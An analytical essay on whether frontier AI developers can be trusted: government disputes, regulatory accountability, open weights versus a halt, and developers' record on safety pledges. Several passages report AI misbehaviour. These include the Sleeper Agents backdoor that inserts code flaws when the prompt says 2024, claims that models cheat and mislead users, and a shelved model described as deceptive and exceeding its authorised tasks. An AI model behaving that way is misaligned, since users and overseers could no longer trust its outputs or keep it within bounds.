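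An earlier dispute suggested a worse motive, retaliation against a critic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally blocked these measures. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly, which would violate the First Amendment. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

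One can side with the Pentagon on the original question, since an elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how a country defends itself. The ruling also shows courts restraining an administration, as they should on the democratic view. But an administration that punishes a critic through procurement could also do so by delaying the critic's next model. Amodei is right to ask for protections against favouritism, though they also serve his company's interests.

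The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, is weak on independence and capacity. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025, the Secretary of Commerce gave it its current name, replacing "AI Safety Institute", and changed its mission without a vote in Congress. Khan observes that government lacks the model access, testing methods and talent needed for a full evaluation. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the developers, which would be quick but would let the companies help design the tests used on their own models.

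The FAA made a similar bargain with aircraft manufacturers. It had long let their employees do much of the certification work, partly because it could not do everything itself. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that taking the work back would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. MCAS, a flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the plane's nose down because of a reading from a single faulty sensor. Key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

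Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A House committee uncovered a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did work on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. The FAA had reason to delegate, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, but delegation became dangerous when the FAA no longer knew enough to notice what Boeing had left out. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with them.

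Anyone who wants an FAA for AI should therefore plan for this failure too. Unlike Boeing's employees, verifiers under the FRONTIER Act must be independent of the industry they check. But an Under Secretary with too few staff could still come to depend on them much as the FAA depended on Boeing. The bill's main protection is a yearly report to Congress by its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, on how independent the verifiers are.

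### How a public body can answer for its decisions

A regulator is easier to hold to account if it publishes its criteria before it applies them and gives reasons for each decision. Anyone it rules against should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Legislators should be able to question its officials and change its powers, and courts should be able to overturn its unlawful decisions. In Bovens's terms, criteria and reasons give a forum, the body to which the regulator answers, something to question, and appeals and review mean the regulator may face consequences.

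The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers do fairly well by this standard. Each order must state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress would receive every order, along with a report on their use twice a year. The bill also makes this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could not avoid the procedure by sending another letter on the same grounds.

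But only the developer has these rights of appeal. If the Secretary wrongly allowed a dangerous model, the people at risk would have no equivalent right to a hearing. The agency will probably become more lenient over time if it is sued only for its strict decisions.

The procedure for making general rules is more balanced. The Administrative Procedure Act, which would govern the Under Secretary's regulations, requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and give reasons for its decision. Khan thinks this protects against regulatory capture, because an agency that can revise its standards at will is open to influence from whichever company has the most technical expertise.

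### Citizens' assemblies

Most people never comment on a proposed regulation, and those who do often represent organised interests. A citizens' assembly is a way to hear from people who don't comment. The organisers choose perhaps a hundred people by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Over several weekends the members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. An assembly could suit questions that technical knowledge cannot settle, such as how much risk of disaster to accept in return for faster medical progress.

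Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens in 2016 and 2017 to consider its near-total ban on abortion. The members recommended a much more liberal law, and in 2018 two thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

Nothing as consequential has happened in AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions, then trained an experimental model on the results. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The participants did not deliberate together as an assembly would, and Anthropic decided what to do with their answers.

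An assembly's influence depends mostly on what the people who convened it must do afterwards. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of them and his government later weakened many others. A company that convened an assembly on AI could gain an appearance of consent while keeping all its power. A legislature could instead put the question to the assembly and commit to a public reply and a vote. The legislature should still make the final decision, because voters can remove its members but not people chosen by lot.

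### People outside the country that makes the rules

Most of the people at risk would have no say in even an ideal American law. An Indian hospital may be as exposed to an AI-assisted cyberattack as an American one, but Indians do not elect Congress. Scharpf identified the same problem, on a much smaller scale, with the German central bank.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought that demanding full democracy was unrealistic, since there is no world electorate, and that accepting whatever governments agree to was too lax. On their account, a legitimate institution has the continuing consent of democratic states and does not persistently violate basic human rights. It provides benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and its conduct does not badly contradict its own goals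 and procedures. It must also give outsiders the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions, and be open to challenges to its goals as well as its performance.

On 23 November 2026, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The UN General Assembly had already set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel can help provide the information that Buchanan and Keohane ask for, but it cannot inspect developers or give them orders.

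A body that could do those things would need the United States and China to take part, since most frontier developers are based there. China's consent would make an agreement far more effective. It would add less to the agreement's legitimacy on Buchanan and Keohane's account, because they rely on democratic governments to connect an institution to the people it affects. An American refusal would damage both the agreement's effectiveness and its legitimacy.

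International inspectors would also need something they could measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records. Nobody can yet account for a developer's computing power as reliably. A government that cannot tell whether its rivals are complying has a reason not to comply itself.

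## The view that nobody should be trusted with this power

David Hume advised designers of constitutions to suppose that every man is a knave, though he admitted this is false of most people. Some critics of frontier developers similarly argue that nobody should hold so much power that everyone else's safety depends on their honesty. Critics can hold this view without thinking that the companies or their overseers are dishonest. Among these critics, advocates of open models would spread the technology until nobody controls it, while supporters of a halt would stop anyone from building more powerful systems.

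### The case for spreading the power

Gavin Baker, a technology investor, responded to Amodei's September essay by writing, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence". Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but added that the proposals would be good for his business in the long run (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). Sacks made a similar point in August, writing that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

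Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Sacks does but also opposes concentrating power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is an Anthropic policy that let its models silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski criticizes the company for assuming that the decision was its to make.

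The US government used the same kind of power in June, when it ordered restrictions on foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Kahn notes that the order helped prompt the British government to study how losing American models would affect the country. A foreign business that depends on such a model has to trust both the model's developer and the US government.

### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

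Many of these critics also think safety rules would worsen the concentration. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley was already warning of regulatory capture in 2023, according to Mollman's *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*. Sacks accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Newcomer summarises the worry that rules would turn today's leaders into "government-anointed winners".

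This could happen through the cost of compliance. Suppose the rules cost every company $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of the $65 billion annual revenue rate that Kahn gives for Anthropic in August, but 20% of a start-up's $100 million revenue. A slowdown could also help the leaders, because if every developer has to slow down equally, whoever is ahead at the start stays ahead.

Amodei answers that Anthropic favours rules that restrict the largest developers and spare smaller ones. Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue would remove the start-up's problem, because the same $20 million would be at most 4% of a covered company's revenue. He would also slow only the best models, so that challengers could catch up. This answers part of the charge, but a challenger that caught up would face the same limit and find it hard to overtake the leaders, so the limit would still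 give them some protection.

Motives don't settle the matter. Gurley's profession profits from start-ups, and a company that sincerely fears its own technology may support the same rules as one that wants to keep out rivals. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports Joe Lonsdale's warning that safety rules could create an oligopoly. His criticism is more interesting because his investment in Anthropic would presumably benefit from one.

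The effects of the rules matter more. Kahn points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But opening a restaurant is cheap, while Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Even when the United States had no federal safety law for frontier developers, that cost limited the field to a few companies, so dropping safety rules probably wouldn't add many more. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against rules that restrict open models, which compete with the leading companies' products at a much lower price.

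### How a downloadable model reduces the need for trust

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which users can download, run and modify. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Baker's firm, Atreides Management, but not Anthropic. Many signatories sell chips, computing or software to people who use open models.

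Their case still has merit, because anyone with the weights can test the model without permission, choose the tests and publish the results. The developer cannot hide a failure that an outsider finds, and has no right to redact the results. Researchers can also repeat a test years later on exactly the same model.

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to the developer. Because it holds the file, it also knows that it is using the same model it tested last month. The developer cannot secretly weaken the model's answers, and neither the developer nor a government can switch it off remotely.

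Customers can also leave. A business that has adapted an open model to its work can move the model to another supplier, so a supplier that wants to keep that customer has to treat it well. This is close to Hardin's encapsulated interest, and it protects even customers who never leave, as long as the supplier knows they could.

### What the weights do not show

The think tank Brookings distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish information about the training data and the code that produced the weights. Without that information, a user cannot easily tell whether a model was trained on private medical records or on questions from a test it later passed.

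People who have a model's weights still can't predict everything it will do. The weights are billions or trillions of numbers set by training, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that people who can see these numbers mostly can't tell how they work. A developer could therefore hide a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

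If a backdoor's trigger is a four-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. Researchers who can study the weights may find a quicker way, which is an advantage of open models. But a user who has found no backdoor still has to rely partly on whoever trained the model.

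Open weights also leave developers with much of their power, because they still decide whether to release their next model. Amodei adds that open models still need chips, so releasing them shifts some power to whoever owns the most computing capacity, often the frontier developers. To remedy this, Konwinski proposes a research commons, paid for with public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on advanced models without joining a private company. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest developers.

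### A released model cannot be recalled

The main objection to open weights is that the developer can't control what other people do with them. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix the flaw, or restrict or withdraw the model. Anthropic argues that it is very hard to put safeguards on an open model or monitor its use, and that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, and their copies will survive even if the developer deletes its own.

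A downloadable model therefore replaces trust in one company with trust in everyone who can run it. Suppose 100,000 people download a dangerous model, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%. If a company that kept the model closed had a 2% chance of causing the same disaster, the public would be safer leaving it with the company. The figures are invented, but they show that whether spreading a technology makes people safer depends on the kind of harm. It protects them from abuses that require a monopoly, such as an AI-enabled coup, but exposes them to harm that one person could do alone.

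Microsoft and its co-signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. A developer would also lose control of a closed model's weights if thieves copied them. Anthropic doubts that defence will always keep up with attack, since a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

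Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The open letter prefers protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If an open model had a dangerous ability, that rule would allow action only after copies had spread, though it is sensible for most software, where people can repair the damage and update the product. Testing before release seems the better policy for such models, but it returns some power to whoever sets the tests.

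### The case for a halt

Supporters of a halt think frontier AI is too dangerous either to spread or to guard. The best-known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if built with anything like current methods.

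Scher and colleagues at MIRI give an argument that doesn't require certainty about extinction. Developers train a model rather than writing its goals in code they can check, and nobody can yet say with confidence how it will act in situations unlike its training. Current models cheat on tasks and mislead users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. If a superintelligent system had the wrong goals and took control, people would have no chance to correct the mistake.

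If nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, that would undermine every arrangement for making developers trustworthy. Neither an auditor nor a board of careful trustees can confirm that a model is safe if no known test can establish that. After an irreversible failure, there might be nobody left to hold the developer to account. Even a completely honest developer would not be trustworthy, because it would not be competent at the task.

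The argument's strength depends on the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and observe that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller risks. The respondents' estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and someone who put the risk at one in ten thousand could reasonably weigh it against the diseases that more capable AI might help cure.

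Public support for a halt grew in 2026. In September campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). On 20 October a walkout to "Freeze AI" was held across 50 American cities and college campuses, though KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. A month later hundreds marched in London for a pause, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026).

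Not all of these protesters share MIRI's argument. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions created Irreplaceable, which organised the American walkout, and one sign outside OpenAI read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Many protesters wanted a pause so that Congress and the public could set the rules. Democratic legislation might satisfy them, but it would not satisfy MIRI unless it kept people from building superintelligence before they knew how to make it safe.

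### Who would enforce it

A halt also needs people in charge. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

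The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the limit on training would no longer stop it. Governments would therefore have to use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the forbidden research. If a country defied the ban, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to disrupting its projects.

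This would give the enforcers a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends, and to limit this risk they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They think the current course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, that control might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals".

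Supporters of a halt have a good reply to the objection that it merely moves the trust elsewhere. Inspectors would mostly have to find and monitor chips, which is easier than judging whether a new kind of mind is safe. The United States and China would also check each other, as rivals do under arms control treaties, so neither would have to believe the other's promises. But inspections work less well for research, which leaves no stock of chips to count. Rivalry between the two governments also wouldn't protect their own citizens or smaller countries from them. Each government might also be tempted to exempt a secret military project while enforcing the ban on everyone else.

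MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance proposals suggests building an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal powers that would make a halt possible, before countries agree that they need a halt. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) describes a July letter in which 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked for something similar, urging the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. An off switch would postpone the final decision on whether to halt, but its owners would have much of the monitoring power from the start.

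### What would change their minds

Open-weight advocates and supporters of a halt propose opposite remedies, but both would judge any arrangement by what happens if the wrong person ends up in charge. A dishonest developer can do less harm to people who hold their own copies of its models, and a reckless one can do less if inspectors keep it from training a superintelligence. Both remedies are weaker if the wrong person is instead a malicious user of an open model or an official who controls the inspections. The two remedies conflict most over the next frontier model, since MIRI's proposal for a halt would leave existing models in use.

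By the open letter's standard, demonstrated harm should change open-weight advocates' minds. The clearest case would be a serious attack in which an open model gave attackers help they could not have got from closed models or published research. Controlled trials could supply similar evidence without a disaster, by measuring whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. Evidence that new companies kept reaching the frontier under strict safety rules would weaken the charge of regulatory capture. The case against releasing open models would be weaker if they stayed harmless after determined attempts to remove their safeguards.

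Scher and colleagues list conditions that might justify lifting a halt, including a research field with years of success at alignment problems, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A useful early sign would be if teams could reliably find hidden goals that another team had planted in models, without being told what to look for. Evidence about enforcement also matters, because a halt would look much less safe if a government hid a large data centre from inspectors for years. That government would have carried on while the countries that obeyed the halt stopped.

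## Have developers kept promises that were costly to keep?

Anyone who relies on developers' promises needs evidence from times when a company would have gained by breaking one. A developer may keep a promise to describe what its new model can do, but it would probably have described the model anyway to sell it. A developer provides better evidence when it keeps a promise by giving up a contract, a lead over its rivals or a large share of its computing power.

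Promises can also fail in different ways. A company breaks a promise if it doesn't do what it said while the promise still applies. It may instead revise the promise, openly or quietly, before keeping it requires a sacrifice. Or it may follow the promise's wording but defeat its purpose. Critics tend to call all three breaches, but people who relied on an openly revised promise at least had a chance to notice and object.

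### What the scorecards found

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and looked for evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

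The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17% or 23%, depending on which of the paper's two scores for Palantir is used. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. A sensible company might keep its defences secret, and several of the signatories hardly develop models. Scores based on public evidence can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

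All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. We would expect this pattern if companies kept the promises that were good for business, but also if they kept more promises and published only the evidence that was good for business. We can't tell from the study which happened.

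One promise in the Seoul pledge of 2024, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. The number of signatories later grew from 16 to 20, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published one, although the deadline had passed in February 2025. These companies broke a promise that required little more than some staff time to keep.

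Reviewers for the latest edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the top four companies had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models came close to agreed danger levels. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the review in July 2026.

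The grades mostly measure how good a company's practices are, so a company that made modest promises and kept them could still fail. Companies also score higher on a few indicators if they agree with the Future of Life Institute, for example by endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

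### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Computing power is a developer's scarcest resource, so keeping this promise would require a large sacrifice.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received this computing power and got far less through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at 1% to 2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained that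 safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the promised 20% of its computing power had always been meant for safety work across the company. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which made the promise and introduced the team together. But the promise was also badly worded. One of Fortune's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

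Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. On the narrowest reading, it promised 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If its total grew to 250 units within a year, 5 units would be 2% of that, so even the New Yorker's figure might be close to what it promised. OpenAI probably still broke the promise as most people understood it at the time, but outsiders can't prove this because OpenAI never published how it divided its computing power.

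### Safety reports that came late

The White House commitments also included publishing reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. The company had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework.

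xAI's missed deadline was a plain breach. Google's and OpenAI's cases are closer to keeping a promise in form only, since each company relied on a label that it had chosen itself. People could use the "experimental" Gemini just as they could use a finished product, and they did so before they could read about its risks. None of these reports would have been very expensive to write. The costly part would have been holding a model back for a few weeks until the report was ready, and the companies chose not to. California's SB 53 has since made such reports a legal duty.

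### How the promises themselves have changed

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the safety frameworks of the seven developers that had revised theirs. About 300 changed in substance. In 75% of these cases, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If we count every addition as a strengthening, that share falls to just under half of all changes. Neither figure measures how important the changes were, and abandoning one promise to pause could matter more than adding dozens of promises to write reports.

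Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. For 30% of the changes, the account gave no sign of the change. For another 34%, it mentioned the general subject but not whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, or how. Together, these two groups made up 64% of all changes, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Language models did much of the classification, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% figure is less reliable than the 30%.

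Some of the changes are easy to see when the texts are side by side. The two Google DeepMind quotations and the promise of outside access come from Zhu's study.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording | The company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pausing | It would not train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | It will delay if it has a significant lead, or until it matches rivals that all have strong safeguards | A careful company that paused alone would let careless ones set the pace |
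| OpenAI, release | It would deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the adjustment |
| OpenAI, outside access | It would "continue to enable external research and government access" | It may use third-party evaluation at its discretion | None of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this |
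| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its capability levels |

Google DeepMind's change from a numerical threshold to the word "substantially" looks minor, but it makes the promise harder to break because the company can decide for itself whether the threshold has been met. Researchers could disagree about whether progress had doubled, but they would be judging it against a fixed number.

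### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to present its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily wait.

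Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so reaching one did not persuade governments or rivals to act. Federal politics had turned against regulation. No single company seemed able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and the think tank RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* says the board approved the change unanimously.

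The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in 2024, widened the clause to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say Anthropic nonetheless gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who believed it was.

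Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest about a promise it was unlikely to keep. They also note Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate the cost (cited in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

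Strictly speaking, Anthropic revised its promise rather than breaking it. It announced the main change, and it says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals pressed ahead. But the promise was valuable mainly because it would have applied in that situation. People can't rely much on a promise if the company can withdraw it shortly before it becomes hard to keep.

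Anthropic's argument also depends on the world being safer with Anthropic near the front than with whoever would replace it. That may be true, but every developer is likely to believe the same about itself, and none of them will stop if they all act on that belief.

Anthropic was less open about the revision than the announcement suggests. Zhu counted 86 substantive changes, of which 56 weakened the policy and 4 strengthened it, and found no mention of 27 of the 86 in Anthropic's account. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

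Some of Anthropic's earlier changes also came shortly before a promise would have applied. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. It disclosed the change and argued that few employees could steal a model anyway. It did build the filters against weapons-related requests that its policy called for, and turned them on for Opus 4 as a precaution, which it says it could do at a reasonable cost. So far, Anthropic has revised the part of its policy that might have stopped its work, while keeping the parts it could carry out at a reasonable cost.

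### Clauses about rivals

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies that consider, in their frameworks, how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. That reasoning can be sound for a single release.

Judging a model's risk against rivals' models works less well over many releases. Suppose each company will release a model if it is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. After eight releases that each go to that limit, the risk has more than doubled, though every company has followed its own rule. A fixed limit would prevent this, but only if companies kept to it when a rival did not. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment would at least let outsiders see the rise begin. Anthropic's competitor clauses were still in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in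 July 2026.

### When developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of these flaws, across nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first, and in June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

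Anthropic probably lost about two months of wider sales by withholding its best model. But its February policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the decision is evidence of good judgement more than of a promise kept. A sceptic could add that withholding a model publicises its abilities, and that a very large model is expensive to offer to everyone.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Giving up a planned release in a close race was a real loss, though OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Commercial caution might have led to the same decision, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them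 or exceeds its instructions.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on military use in its dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a developer keeping a costly promise. It lost the contract and, for a time, much of its other federal business. In the same month, it gave up its promise to pause. One difference is that the refusal meant losing some customers, while a long pause could have meant losing its place among the leading developers.

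According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic was one of four companies that dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, so even in this case it was defending only what remained of a broader restriction. When reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company can't fully keep a promise about how customers use its model if it can't see what they do with it.

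### The chemical industry's experience

Chemical companies made similar promises after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and openness with neighbours. In its first decade, the programme did not require outside certification and had no effective penalties.

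Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox argued that this happened because poor performers could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change little.

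A comparison with non-members matters because the whole industry was getting cleaner, so members' emissions might have fallen just as much without the programme. AI developers' safety practices have also improved in some ways since 2023, but over the same period their models became more dangerous and governments paid more attention. Improvement alone therefore does not show that the promises worked.

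Later research was discouraging about pollution but less so about accidents. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, they found that it cut accidents by about two thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI developers behave the same way, they will keep promises about failures that drive away customers more reliably than promises about dangers that fall mainly on outsiders. The comparison isn't exact, since there are only a few frontier developers and each gets far more scrutiny than a typical chemical plant.

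### The records that would settle the question

King and Lenox could do their study because a 1986 law made plants report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Nobody has comparable records for AI developers. The public learns about their conduct mostly from the companies themselves, which have reason to advertise restraint, and from former employees and reporters, who are more likely to reveal failures. A company that quietly delayed a model to keep a promise might get no credit.

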